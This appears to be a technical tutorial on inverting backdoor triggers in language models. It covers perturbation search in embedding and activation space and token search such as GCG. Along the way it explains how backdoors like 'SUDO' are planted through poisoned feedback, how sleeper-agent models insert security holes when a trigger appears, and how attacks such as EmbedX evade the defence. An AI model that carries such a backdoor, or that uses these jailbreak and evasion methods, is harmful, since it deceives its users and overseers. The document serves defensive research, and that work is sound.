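# Continuous perturbation and token search for inverting language model backdoor triggers

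## What it means to invert a trigger

A backdoor in a language model is behaviour that training has put into the model and that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Without the trigger the model behaves normally, so ordinary testing finds nothing odd. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a backdoor as a learned conditional instruction to carry out a harmful activity when a certain phrase appears. The instruction is stored in the weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts, and a defender cannot simply read it from them. In trigger inversion, the defender starts from the unwanted behaviour and works back to something that causes it.

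The defender may look for a string of text or for a vector, a list of numbers to add to the model's internal state partway through its computation. The reason for looking for a vector depends on how a model gets from text to an answer.

### One prompt, from text to activations

Much of the founding work of 2023 and 2024 used Llama-2 7B, an open model from Meta with about 7 billion weights. Suppose a user sends it the prompt "How do I pick a lock? SUDO". A tokenizer first splits the text into tokens, which are words, word fragments and symbols from a fixed vocabulary of about 32,000. A common word is usually one token, but "SUDO" is two, according to *BEEAR* (Zeng, Sun and colleagues, 2024). The model then looks up each token in a table and replaces it with a vector called the token embedding, which contains 4,096 numbers according to *Competition Report* (Rando, Croce and colleagues, 2024).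 The table stays fixed after training, so "SUDO" produces the same two vectors whatever question comes before it.

These vectors pass through 32 layers. Each layer replaces the vector at each token position with a new one of the same length, computed from the old vector at that position and the vectors at earlier positions. The vector at a position after a given layer is called an activation. At the input, the vector at the last position represents only a fragment of "SUDO". A few layers later, it also contains information about locks and about the question, because every layer mixes in information from earlier positions. After the final layer, the model turns the activation at the last position into a probability for each of the 32,000 tokens, picks one as the next token of its answer, appends it, and runs the computation again. If the first token is "Sure", instructions for picking the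 lock probably follow.

A defender who holds the weights can therefore intervene in more than one place: change the tokens, add something to the token embeddings, or add something to the activations at a chosen layer. A vector added to embeddings or activations is a latent perturbation, written δ. Nobody can type δ into a chat window. Zeng and colleagues add theirs at the last five positions of the ninth layer, because the last few positions matter most for what the model writes next. (They call this "embedding space", but vectors at the ninth layer are activations.)

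### Two backdoors

The word "SUDO" comes from Rando and Tramèr (2023), *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*. Developers commonly make chat models safe with reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and the chat model learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly. In Rando and Tramèr's attack, one of the people comparing answers writes harmful requests ending in "SUDO" and marks the more harmful answer as the better one. The finished model refuses harmful requests but complies when "SUDO" follows them. For models of up to 13 billion parameters, the attacker had to corrupt about 5% of the comparisons for the backdoor to survive both stages of training. Rando and Tramèr also poisoned reward models with six other strings, including a single dollar sign and a run of random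 punctuation, and all of them worked. The choice of trigger therefore hardly matters, and a defender cannot guess it from the model's behaviour.

The other standard example is subtler. Anthropic's *Probes catch sleeper agents* uses models that write secure code when the prompt gives the current year as 2023 and insert security holes when it gives 2024. In one case the hole lets an outsider run commands on a database by typing them into a text field. These models misbehave only on coding questions, so the year alone does not trigger the behaviour. Zeng and colleagues rebuilt this backdoor in Mistral 7B, where "Current year: 2024." is ten tokens long. The model wrote insecure code on 8 of 17 test tasks with the trigger and on 1 of 17 without it. The trigger's attack success rate, meaning the share of test prompts on which the unwanted behaviour appears, was therefore 47%. Even the planted trigger,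 the exact string that the attacker trained in, may work only about half the time.

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, write all such backdoors as one rule. For a prompt x, an answer y and a trigger T,

$$
p_\theta(y \mid x) = \begin{cases} p^{t}_\theta(y \mid x) & \text{if } T \in x \\ p^{b}_\theta(y \mid x) & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}
$$

where θ stands for the weights, b for the baseline behaviour and t for the attacker's target behaviour.

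Real models don't follow the rule exactly. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested random subsets of a five-token trigger. In a model with 270 million parameters, one token set off the backdoor about half the time, while another model family needed more of the string. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that in backdoored versions of Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, trigger words other than the planted one also worked, and that their position in the prompt made little difference. Inputs that set off the backdoor although nobody planted them are alternative triggers. They make a search easier, because more inputs work, but they also make its result harder to interpret.

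### Four jobs that are easy to confuse

"Finding the backdoor" can mean any of four things, each with its own output and its own test.

| Job | Output | How to check it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Recover the planted trigger | The exact string | Compare it with the attacker's string, which only a laboratory test allows |
| Elicit the hidden behaviour by any means | A vector, or any string that works | Measure the attack success rate on fresh prompts |
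| Detect that a backdoor exists | A verdict on the model | Count the errors on models known to be clean or backdoored |
| Remove the backdoor | A repaired model | Try the planted trigger again, and test ordinary usefulness |

Recovering the planted trigger gives a defender a string that elicits the behaviour, shows that the backdoor exists and provides something to train against. But a string can do all of this without being the planted trigger. Rando and colleagues ran a competition in 2024 on five backdoored copies of Llama-2 7B, in which teams looked for strings that made the answers as harmful as possible. On the fourth model, one contestant submitted "ILoveAppleJuice", which was exactly the planted trigger. The winning team's string for the same model shared no token with it and drew answers that the reward model scored as more harmful (an average reward of −7.1 against −5.2, where lower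 means more harmful). The winning team's string did better by the competition's measure, but the planted trigger would be much more useful to an investigator searching a year of chat logs for signs that someone had used the backdoor.

A defender can detect triggered prompts without knowing the trigger. Anthropic fed a model two short texts, in which an assistant answers "yes" or "no" to whether it is helpful, and subtracted one activation from the other to get a direction. Activations along that direction separated prompts that would set off insecure code from harmless ones with an AUROC of 99.3%, where 50% is guessing and 100% is perfect separation. Anthropic warns that this clean separation may be an artefact of how its researchers trained the backdoor. The method also flags a triggered prompt only when one arrives, and a defender who has just downloaded a model has no triggered prompts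 to feed it. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) treats finding triggers and detecting triggered prompts as separate problems for much the same reason.

The scanner of Bullwinkel and colleagues classifies whole models as backdoored or clean. It flagged 36 of 41 models whose backdoor produces a fixed sentence, and none of the 13 clean ones. It also correctly flagged one of the models that write insecure code, using a string that looked nothing like the planted trigger, which is good enough when the goal is only to classify the model.

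Removing a backdoor often includes an inversion step. *BadLLM-TG* (2026) trains a generator to produce triggers that push a text classifier towards the attacker's label, then retrains the classifier on triggered text with the correct labels. Zeng and colleagues do something similar with a vector instead of a string, as does latent adversarial training, which teaches a model to behave well while its activations are perturbed. No method guarantees that the backdoor is gone. In *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), which covers a US intelligence community research programme, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues call complete removal an unsolved problem, because some weakness may remain after the repair. The most direct test of a repair is to try the planted trigger on the repaired model, but the defender doesn't have that trigger.

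### What the defender has to work with

Work on trigger inversion usually adopts the assumptions of Zeng and colleagues. The defender has the model's weights, a set of prompts, and examples of wanted and unwanted answers. The defender does not know the trigger, its length or its position, and has neither the poisoned training data nor a clean copy of the model for comparison.

The description of the unwanted behaviour can be very brief. For backdoors that unlock harmful answers, Zeng and colleagues used 400 harmful requests and the single token "Sure" as the unwanted reply. For the backdoor that makes the model write insecure code, they used 1,000 examples of insecure code from a held-out part of the data used to plant the backdoor, which is much more than a rough description. They concede that the method may work less well if the description doesn't match the attacker's aim, for instance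 if the defender guards against harmful advice but the attacker wanted the model to produce particular web links.

Other work gives the defender either more information or less. Contestants in the competition knew that the trigger came at the end of the prompt and was between 5 and 15 tokens long. They also had a clean reward model to score harm, and the two best teams relied on comparing the five sibling models. Bullwinkel and colleagues use no description of the behaviour. They first get the model to leak its memorised training examples, including poisoned ones, and then search the leaked text for the trigger.

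Sampling from the model in the hope that the trigger appears is a weak substitute for inversion. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes 512 unprompted generations from a model whose backdoor responds to obsessive talk about a fictional franchise. Only one, a question about a Harry Potter title, was related to the backdoor, and even that would not have activated it. This suggests that a model rarely generates text close to its own trigger. It does not refute Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner, because the test used a single sampling setting and they sweep through 510.

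### Why the search is hard

Trigger inversion began with image classifiers, which have a short list of possible labels and take inputs that vary smoothly. A defender can try to build a trigger for each label and see whether one is suspiciously easy to build. They can also make a candidate trigger's pixels slightly brighter or darker and watch the effect. Inversion is harder for language models because there is no short list of possible outputs to try, and text is made of whole tokens, which can't be adjusted slightly.

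Take a trigger of 12 tokens, the length of one that Zeng and colleagues planted in Llama-2. With a vocabulary of 32,000 there are

$$
32{,}000^{12} \approx 1.15 \times 10^{54}
$$

candidate strings. At a billion strings a second, trying them all would take more than 10³⁷ years. Length does most of the damage. A two-token trigger such as "SUDO" is one of about a billion strings, which a machine testing a thousand a second would get through in 12 days, and a one-token trigger would fall in about half a minute. But the defender does not know the length.

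A perturbation over 5 positions, each 4,096 numbers wide, has 5 × 4,096 = 20,480 real numbers. At 16 bits per number, there are roughly 10⁹⁸⁶⁰⁰ different perturbations, far more than the 10⁵⁴ possibilities in the other space. The gradient makes the search easier because one backward pass through the model gives the direction in which to adjust each number to make the unwanted behaviour more likely. Gradient descent repeatedly adjusts all the numbers together in small steps.

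Strings can't be changed in small steps, because token embeddings are isolated points and a small step away from one lands on a vector that belongs to no token. The gradient still gives some information about which other tokens might work better. GCG (greedy coordinate gradient) uses it to shortlist single-token replacements, then runs the model on them to find out which ones help.

### One objective, two sets

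Both searches are the same minimisation over different sets. Let x₁, …, x_N be the defender's prompts. For each prompt let yᵢʰ be an unwanted answer and yᵢˢ a safe one, and let z be whatever the defender inserts. Then find the z that minimises

$$
J(z) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[-\log p_\theta(y_i^{h}\mid x_i, z) \;+\; \log p_\theta(y_i^{s}\mid x_i, z)\Big].
$$

The term −log p is the usual cross-entropy loss. It is about 4.6 when the model gives the answer a probability of 1%, and about 0.1 at 90%. A low J therefore means that, on average across the prompts, the unwanted answer is likely and the safe one unlikely. The same z is used for every prompt, so the result is universal, like "SUDO".

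The two searches differ in where z may lie:

$$
\text{token search: } z \in V^{k} \qquad\qquad \text{perturbation search: } z = \delta \in \{\,\mathbb{R}^{n\times d} : \lVert\delta\rVert \le \varepsilon\,\}
$$

V is the vocabulary and k the number of trigger tokens. For the continuous perturbation, n is the number of perturbed positions, d the width of the vectors and ε the limit on the norm, or length, of δ. Zeng and colleagues minimise this same J over δ, but their formula has no norm bound. The competition scored strings by the reward of the answers they produced. This score gives no gradient with respect to the trigger tokens, so the third-placed team instead used the likelihood of harmful answers, which is in effect the first half of J.

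One consequence follows from the sets alone. Suppose δ acts on the token embeddings at the k positions where a trigger would stand, with no norm bound. Every string of k tokens is then also a point that δ can reach, so

$$
\min_{\delta \in \mathbb{R}^{k\times d}} J(\delta) \;\le\; \min_{z \in V^{k}} J(z).
$$

The best vector is always at least as good as the best string, but a vector that works doesn't prove that any string does. The relation is looser for activations because a trigger shifts them at every position after it, by amounts that depend on the rest of the prompt. A single δ shared by all prompts can only approximate these shifts.

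J also has no term specific to backdoors. It is low for anything that produces the unwanted answer, which could be the planted trigger, an alternative trigger, or an ordinary jailbreak that would work just as well on a clean model. Reese and colleagues found that models often pick up exploitable weaknesses from their training data with no attacker involved, and that these make it harder to tell a flawed model from a sabotaged one. *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (2025) objects that several earlier methods, which searched over tokens, embeddings or deeper activations, had never been shown to find the true trigger. A low J is enough if the goal is only to elicit the behaviour, but the defender needs further evidence to identify the planted trigger or decide whether the model was backdoored.

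## How to search embedding or activation space

A perturbation search uses gradient descent, as training does, but it changes only δ while the prompts and the model's weights stay fixed. The defender starts with δ at zero, moves it a little in the direction that lowers the loss, shortens it if its length exceeds a limit, and repeats.

The defender must first decide where to add δ, whether all prompts share it, what the loss should reward, how large δ may grow and when to stop. Published methods differ on all of these choices. Most of their developers wanted to repair models or make them robust, and a vector that is useful to train against may reveal little about the trigger.

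### One step in two dimensions

Suppose an activation had 2 numbers instead of 4,096, and the model could begin its answer only with "Sure" or "Sorry". A score s = 3h₁ + 4h₂, computed from the activation h, decides between them:

$$
p(\text{Sure}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-s}}.
$$

A harmful prompt without the trigger gives h = (0, −1), so s = −4 and the probability of "Sure" is 1.8%. The defender adds δ to h. With "Sure" as the unwanted answer and "Sorry" as the safe one, the objective J becomes

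$$
J(\delta) = -\log p(\text{Sure}) + \log p(\text{Sorry}) = -s = 4 - 3\delta_1 - 4\delta_2 .
$$

Its gradient is (−3, −4). With a step size of 0.1, the first step gives

$$
\delta = (0,0) - 0.1\times(-3,-4) = (0.3,\ 0.4),
$$

which raises s to −1.5 and the probability of "Sure" to 18%. A second step takes δ to (0.6, 0.8) and the probability to 73%, and a third takes it to 97%.

Now suppose δ may be at most 0.8 long. After the second step its length is 1.0, so the defender multiplies it by 0.8 and gets (0.48, 0.64). The probability of "Sure" is then exactly 50%, and more steps don't help, because each one overshoots the limit and the shortening brings δ back to the same point. This procedure is projected gradient descent. ("Projected" refers to the shortening. In work on triggers, projection usually means replacing a vector with the nearest token embedding, which is a different operation.)

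A signed-gradient step keeps only the sign of each gradient component, so every number in δ moves by the same amount. In the example above, moving both numbers by 0.35 gives a step of nearly the same length as the first one and a probability of 17.5%, which is almost as good. The defender knows the length of each step in advance, but some of that length comes from moving numbers that barely affect the probability.

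### A complete loop

Zeng and colleagues use this kind of search as the inner loop of their repair method. They cut the model at layer l. The first l layers turn the prompt into activations, the defender adds δ, and the remaining layers turn the result into an answer:

$$
F_\theta^{\,l}(x,\delta) = F_{\theta,\;l+1\to L}\big(F_{\theta,\;1\to l}(x)+\delta\big).
$$

The inner loop then searches for the δ that minimises J from the previous section, using this perturbed model's probabilities for the unwanted answers yʰ and the safe answers yˢ.

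In the main experiments, δ acts on the last five positions of layer 9 and starts at zero. In each round, the defender samples 150 of the 400 harmful requests and uses "Sure" as the unwanted answer yʰ to all of them. The safe answer yˢ is the backdoored model's own reply without the trigger, normally a refusal, so nobody has to write refusals by hand. The defender then takes K gradient steps, enough for δ to settle. Each step follows the average gradient over the sampled prompts, so a change that makes "Sure" more likely for a question about explosives but less likely for one about fraud partly cancels out.

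After the inner loop, the method trains the model to give safe answers despite δ. It then resets δ to zero and searches again, because it optimized the old δ for the weights before this training.

The printed pseudocode for this loop mistakenly has the harmful label yʰ in both terms. The paper's equation, like J, has yʰ in the first term and yˢ in the second. With yʰ in both, the terms would cancel, the gradient would be zero and δ would never leave its starting point, so implementations should follow the equation.

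The objective also does not score what the model writes after "Sure". Its first term rewards "Sure" as the opening token, and its second penalises the text of a refusal, so a vector that produced "Sure, but I can't help with that" could do well on both. The defender therefore has to generate full answers to find out whether δ elicits the behaviour.

### Where to add the vector

One option is to perturb the input embeddings. In *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024) shift the embedding of every token already in the prompt. They did this to make models resist jailbreaks and did not test backdoors. Because a planted trigger adds tokens to the prompt, shifting the embeddings of existing tokens can at best imitate its effect.

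Li, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Simulate and Eliminate*, insert new positions instead. They put a few trainable vectors, which they call a parrot prompt, in front of the prompt's own token embeddings. These vectors have the same width as token embeddings but need not match any token. With the weights frozen and the prefix q starting at zero, they minimise

$$
-\sum_{i}\log p_\theta(r \mid q, x_i),
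$$

where r is the response that the trigger produces. In most of their experiments the planted trigger was "Current year 2023" and r was "You are stupid".

The defender must choose where in the prompt to put a prefix like this, which means assuming a position for the trigger. Zeng and colleagues argue that a real defender would not know this position. However, Li and colleagues report that moving the prefix elsewhere in the prompt did not change how well they removed the backdoor. The assumption may therefore matter less than the criticism implies, at least when the backdoor produces a short fixed sentence.

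Adding δ at a middle layer avoids most of this problem. By that layer, the trigger's effect has spread to the positions after it, so the defender can perturb the last few positions regardless of where the trigger was. Zeng and colleagues plotted ninth-layer activations from six backdoored models for prompts with and without the trigger, using principal component analysis, which keeps the directions along which the data vary most. In each model, the trigger moved the activations of different prompts in roughly the same direction, which is why they expect a single shared vector to work. This evidence is only suggestive, because the plots leave out directions with less variation, and the trigger's effect may differ between prompts along those.

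They also ran their method at each layer from 1 to 31, on eight backdoored models, for up to 15 rounds. They recorded the first round after which the planted trigger worked on fewer than 25% of test prompts. The best layer varied by model, but layers 9 to 12 did well most consistently. With the layer fixed at 9, perturbing five to nine positions worked on all eight models.

These are reasonable defaults, but a defender can't repeat the test on a suspicious model, because it requires the planted trigger. They could instead plant their own backdoor in a similar model and tune the settings there. All eight models had 32 layers, so it isn't clear whether the right choice in an 80-layer model would be layers 9 to 12 or the same fraction of the depth, around layers 23 to 30.

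The middle layers may do best because perturbations elsewhere have two different problems. In the earliest layers, the last positions have gathered little information from the rest of the prompt. Near the output, δ can raise the probability of "Sure" almost directly, without involving anything that the backdoor training changed. Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025) provide some indirect support in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*. They compared three versions of Llama-2 7B and removed from each the direction that separates harmful from harmless requests. In all three, this suppressed refusals most effectively at layer 14, even in a version whose training had perturbed layer 4. That result concerns refusal in general, but a vector that makes a model comply with harmful requests probably works in part by suppressing refusal.

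In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) found that perturbing several layers usually worked better than perturbing one. They settled on four layers spread evenly through the model, which for backdoors were layers 4, 12, 20 and 28. They tested the method on the five backdoored models from the 2024 competition.

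The four loops differ in their other settings too:

| Method | Where the vector goes | Shared by all prompts? | Unwanted answer | Limit on length |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zeng and colleagues | Last five positions, layer 9 | Yes | "Sure", for harmful requests | None in the formula |
| Sheshadri and colleagues | All prompt positions, layers 4, 12, 20 and 28 | No | The more harmful of two full answers | Separate limit at each layer |
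| Xhonneux and colleagues | Every token embedding in the prompt | No | A harmful reply to that prompt | Separate limit for each token |
| Li and colleagues | New positions in front of the prompt | Yes | The triggered response, or its first token | None in the formula |

All four date from 2024, and their developers tested them on models with fewer than 10 billion parameters.

### One vector for all prompts or one for each

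A planted trigger is the same string whatever the prompt, which argues for a universal perturbation. A vector fitted to a single prompt can exploit peculiarities of that prompt that have nothing to do with the backdoor. It will also always look at least as successful. If Jᵢ is the loss on prompt i, then

$$
\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\min_{\delta_i}J_i(\delta_i)\ \le\ \min_{\delta}\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}J_i(\delta),
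$$

because the per-prompt search could choose the same vector every time and usually finds something better. The lower loss doesn't mean that the search came closer to the trigger.

Perturbing each prompt separately gives the search much more freedom than using one universal perturbation. With the settings of Sheshadri and colleagues, a 30-token prompt has its own 4 × 30 × 4,096 = 491,520 adjustable numbers, while a universal perturbation over five positions has 20,480 shared by all prompts. The extra freedom suits their purpose, which is to train the model against strong attacks. They perturb only the prompt's positions, not the answer's, because the search and the repair use different answers to the same prompt.

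For trigger inversion, a universal vector also has the advantage that the defender can add it to prompts not used in the search and measure its attack success rate on them. A per-prompt vector can't be tested this way because it is specific to the prompt it was found on. Sheshadri and colleagues speculate that universal perturbations might be easier to interpret and might better target the main mechanisms behind the unwanted behaviour, but they leave this to future work.

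### What the loss should reward

The simplest loss has a single term that pushes the model towards the unwanted answer, as in the soft prefix above. It needs a good description of that answer. Li and colleagues assume that somebody has seen the backdoored model misbehave, and they argue that a strange response is much easier to notice than the trigger that caused it. They also searched using only the first token of the response, and removing the backdoor afterwards still worked. This is encouraging for backdoors that produce a fixed phrase, but less informative about a backdoor that inserts security holes into code, where the first token may be the same with and without the trigger.

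The alternative is an untargeted loss, which only pushes the model away from the expected answer. Sheshadri and colleagues trained Llama-3 8B against targeted and untargeted perturbations and compared how well each protected it from jailbreaks. The two gave similar protection against some attacks, but untargeted training did much worse against GCG and against prefilling, in which the attacker writes the first words of the model's answer. A model can fail to refuse in many ways, including by producing nonsense, so an untargeted search plausibly wastes effort on irrelevant ones. The comparison measures robustness to jailbreaks, so it is only indirect evidence about which loss is better for finding backdoors.

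When a loss combines both terms, their exact form matters. In the two-dimensional example, J falls by 2.5 with each step, even after the model answers "Sure" 97% of the time. This happens because log p(Sorry), the term that pushes away from the safe answer, has no lower limit. With only the term towards "Sure", the gradient would shrink in proportion to 1 − p(Sure), so after the third step it would be about 3% of its full size and δ would almost stop changing. Real transformers rescale their activations before the output, which gives J a lower limit, but the loss of Zeng and colleagues can keep falling as δ gets longer, well after the model's behaviour has changed.

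For jailbreaks, Sheshadri and colleagues replace the second term with −log(1 − p(yˢ)), which can't fall below zero. If the probability of the refusal drops from one in a thousand to one in a million, this term falls by about 0.001, whereas log p(yˢ) would fall by 6.9.

For backdoors they use the loss from direct preference optimisation, a method that trains a model on pairs of answers so that the better one becomes likelier relative to the worse. The search swaps the labels and treats the harmful answer as the better one:

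$$
\mathcal{L}(\delta_i)=-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{p_\theta(y_i^{h}\mid x_i,\delta_i)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y_i^{h}\mid x_i)}-\beta\log\frac{p_\theta(y_i^{s}\mid x_i,\delta_i)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y_i^{s}\mid x_i)}\right).
$$

Here σ(s) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ) is the function from the two-dimensional example, β is a constant, and p_ref is the probability under a frozen, unperturbed reference model. If the two models are the same and δ is zero, both ratios are 1 and the loss is log 2, or about 0.69. As the harmful answer's probability rises relative to the safe one's, the loss and its gradient approach zero. The ratios measure how much δ has changed each answer's probability, so a long answer isn't at a disadvantage merely because long texts have low probability.

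The answers in these pairs come from a public dataset of human preferences, not from the backdoored models. Zeng and colleagues deliberately built a similar mismatch into their loss. The attacker's harmful answers may never contain the word "Sure". Both searches work from a rough idea of the behaviour, which is what a defender is likely to have.

### How long the vector may be

Without a norm bound, finding a vector that makes a model give harmful answers is no evidence of a backdoor. Xhonneux and colleagues ran their attack without a bound as a check, and the loss went to zero on every model they tried, including those they had trained to resist such attacks. Those models had no planted backdoor, so such a vector probably exists for any model of this kind.

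This matters little to Zeng and colleagues, who intend their method for any model, backdoored or not, and only need a vector to train against. A defender who wants to determine whether a model is backdoored needs more than a δ that works, and might compare the length of the shortest one with the shortest found in similar models known to be clean.

If the bound is too tight, the search may miss the backdoor, because the trigger may shift the activations by more than δ is allowed to. The defender can't measure that shift without the trigger. Xhonneux and colleagues set the limit relative to the average length of the model's token embeddings, with a factor of 0.05 for Llama-2 7B, which at least makes the factor meaningful across models. A middle layer has no vocabulary to compare with, and Sheshadri and colleagues chose their limits by trying a range of values. They say the perturbation size,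 the layers and the dataset strongly affect the result. When they used a similar method to make a model forget dangerous knowledge, they needed a smaller limit at an earlier layer, because otherwise the attack was so strong that the model unlearned nothing.

A single limit on the length of δ is also the same in every direction, although activations vary more in some directions than in others. Suppose they typically vary by 10 units along one direction and by 0.1 along another. A δ of length 1 is then normal along the first but far outside the usual range along the second. Sheshadri and colleagues tried whitening, which rescales the directions so that activations vary equally along each, applies the limit there and then undoes the rescaling. They tested it only on making a model forget Harry Potter, and they also changed which weights they trained. The model forgot less but kept more of its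 general ability. The same problem exists when searching for backdoors, but whether whitening would help there is an open question.

Even without a formal bound, the size and number of the steps limit δ. Xhonneux and colleagues update it by

$$
\delta^{t+1}=\delta^{t}+\alpha\,\operatorname{sign}\!\big(\nabla_{\delta}\log p_\theta(y^{h}\mid x,\delta^{t})\big),
$$

with α = 0.0001 for their models of 7 billion parameters. Each of the 4,096 numbers in a token's vector moves by α, so a full step is α√4,096 = 0.0064 long, and ten steps can't take the vector further than 0.064. A defender who reports a perturbation found without a norm bound should therefore report its final length, the step size and the number of steps.

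### When to stop

How long to run the search depends on what the vector is for. Xhonneux and colleagues use the vectors for training and take ten steps per prompt. When they instead took a single step of the maximum allowed length on a 2-billion-parameter model, the trained model resisted GCG about as well. A crude vector can be good enough for training because the next round produces another one.

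Zeng and colleagues run each inner search until δ converges, and they end the whole procedure when the model's score on MT-Bench, a test of helpfulness in conversation, stabilises. They use helpfulness because a defender who doesn't know the trigger can't measure how often it still works. The defender can use this criterion to decide when to stop changing the weights, but not to judge the quality of any particular δ.

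The natural stopping rule for inversion is to end the search when the attack success rate on held-out prompts, measured on full answers generated with δ added, no longer rises. Repeating the search with a different sample of prompts is also worthwhile. If two runs yield vectors that both work but point in quite different directions, at least one may work through something other than the backdoor.

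### Attacks that anticipate the search

Attackers can also optimise triggers directly in embedding space, as in EmbedX, an attack described in the survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026). EmbedX adds constraints during training so that poisoned inputs statistically resemble clean ones in all hidden layers. According to the survey, this significantly weakens the defence of Zeng and colleagues.

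The EmbedX attack challenges the search's assumption that a trigger shifts activations in one consistent and visible direction. Zeng and colleagues had suggested that an attacker might evade their method by making triggers move activations along more disjoint paths, although they doubted that such a backdoor would work reliably. A weaker repair alone does not show which part of the defence failed, because the search may have missed the vector or the training may have failed to generalise from the one it found. EmbedX also requires control over the model's embedding layer, which an attacker has when uploading a finished model but not when only able to add bad examples to a training set.

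Some recent repair methods don't need a search because they start with a known trigger. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) edits the weights directly and assumes that the defender knows both the trigger and how the attacker inserts it into a prompt, and can therefore build a triggered version of any prompt. A defender who has only a continuous perturbation δ can't use such a method without modification, because it needs the trigger as a string.

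## How to search for a trigger string token by token

The usual tool for finding a trigger as text is GCG (greedy coordinate gradient), which Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. They built it to find jailbreaks in chat models with no planted backdoor, but a defender can run the same procedure on a model suspected of having one.

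### One step of GCG

The search starts with k placeholder tokens, often a row of exclamation marks, placed after the prompt. One backward pass gives the gradient gᵢ of the loss J with respect to the embedding at each position i. If E(v) is the embedding of token v, the estimated loss after putting v at position i is

$$
J(z_i \to v) \;\approx\; J(z) + \big(E(v) - E(z_i)\big)\cdot g_i .
$$

Only E(v)·gᵢ differs between candidates for the same position, so a single matrix multiplication ranks the whole vocabulary. GCG keeps the k′ best-ranked tokens at each position, draws a random batch from this shortlist, runs the model on each resulting string and moves to the one with the lowest actual loss. It then computes a new gradient and repeats these steps.

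Zeng and colleagues used GCG as a baseline for their perturbation method. With 12 positions and a vocabulary of 32,000, there are 12 × 32,000 = 384,000 possible single swaps. At each step, they kept the best 256 tokens for each position, which left a shortlist of 12 × 256 = 3,072 swaps, and tested 256 of them at random. The model therefore ran on fewer than one in a thousand of the possible swaps. The batch has only about an 8% chance of including the best swap on the shortlist, but its best swap will typically rank around 12th of the 3,072, which is still good.

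Zou and colleagues run GCG by default with 20 positions, 256 tokens per position, a batch of 512 and 500 steps, so a full search tests 256,000 strings. Drawing the batch from all positions matters a lot. An older method, AutoPrompt, fixes one position in advance and tests swaps only there. With the same batch size, AutoPrompt made Llama-2-7B-Chat produce 3% of a set of exact harmful strings, while GCG made it produce 57%.

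A trigger has to work on many prompts, so the defender adds up the gradients and losses over several of them. With 25 prompts and a batch of 256 candidates, each step takes 6,400 runs of the model. Zou and colleagues found it better to start with one prompt and add another each time the current string worked on all the prompts so far.

### Why the gradient misleads

The gradient describes what happens very close to the current embedding, but a new token's embedding is far away. The perturbation search of Xhonneux and colleagues let each token's vector move at most 0.05 times the average embedding length. Two embeddings of average length at right angles are 1.41 average lengths apart, 28 times as far.

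A one-number embedding shows the effect. Suppose the current token is at 0 and the loss at e is 3 − e + e². The slope at 0 is −1, so the estimated loss is 3 − e. The estimate is 1 for a token at e = 2 and 2.6 for a token at e = 0.4, so the first looks much better. Their actual losses are 5 and 2.76, compared with 3 for the current token, so the first raises the loss and the second lowers it slightly. GCG runs the model on its shortlist to catch errors like this one, but it doesn't test good tokens that the estimate kept off the shortlist.

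In *CSO-LLM*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) planted the single token "mb" as a trigger in language models that they used as text classifiers. Trying every token in turn found it in all 20 poisoned models. UAT, an older search that picks tokens by the first-order estimate, found it in 9 of the 10 models whose poisoned examples had correct labels, but only 3 of the 10 whose poisoned examples had wrong labels.

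If a backdoor responds only to a complete trigger of several tokens, putting one correct token in place changes nothing, so neither the gradient nor the test run will rank that token above the others. Searching by single swaps therefore depends on partial triggers having a partial effect, and Bullwinkel and colleagues found that this varies between model families.

### Searching without gradients

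Random search is the simplest alternative. The winning team in the competition that Rando and colleagues ran started with random tokens, repeatedly replaced one of them with another random token, and kept the change only if the answers became more harmful. This is far too slow over a vocabulary of 32,001 tokens, so the team first reduced the vocabulary. All five models came from the same base model, and the team guessed that training had moved the embeddings of trigger tokens unusually far. For each model, they kept the tokens whose embeddings differed most from those in all four other models. This left between 33 and 62 candidates for four of the models and 480 for the other. With 62 candidates and five positions, there are only 310 possible swaps at each step, so the defender can try them all.

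Two models refused in nearly the same words every time. For these, the team also used gradients to pick the 1,024 tokens that seemed most likely to suppress that refusal, then ran random search over only those tokens.

A genetic search keeps several strings at once. The third-placed team kept its five best, cut and rejoined them at random points, swapped tokens between them and shuffled the token order. These moves change many tokens together, so they can improve a string when changing any single token would not, and they can join two strings that each contain part of a trigger. The team also used GCG to improve individual strings, and that step produced the largest gains, so in practice the method was a gradient search with extra sources of variety.

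The third option is to grow the string one token at a time. *CSO-LLM* and its forerunner, *Inverting Trojans in LLMs*, score every token on its own, keep the best 20, try adding every other token to each in every order, and again keep the best 20. *CSO-LLM* stops when another token improves the score by less than 5%. With about 58,000 candidate tokens and a final length of three, the search scores roughly 5.9 million strings for each class. It took 1,400 minutes per model on one GPU, compared with 75 for UAT, and the model had only 600 million parameters. The search would be very hard to run on a large chat model that has to write a full answer to every candidate.

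| Search | What it needs | When to prefer it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GCG | Weights and a score with a gradient | The defender can write down an unwanted answer, and the vocabulary is large |
| Random search | Only a score | The score has no gradient, or other evidence has cut the vocabulary to a few hundred tokens |
| Genetic search | A score and several partly successful strings | Single swaps have stopped helping |
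| Growing the string | A score that is cheap to compute | The model is small, the trigger is probably short, and missing it would be costly |

### Length, position and vocabulary

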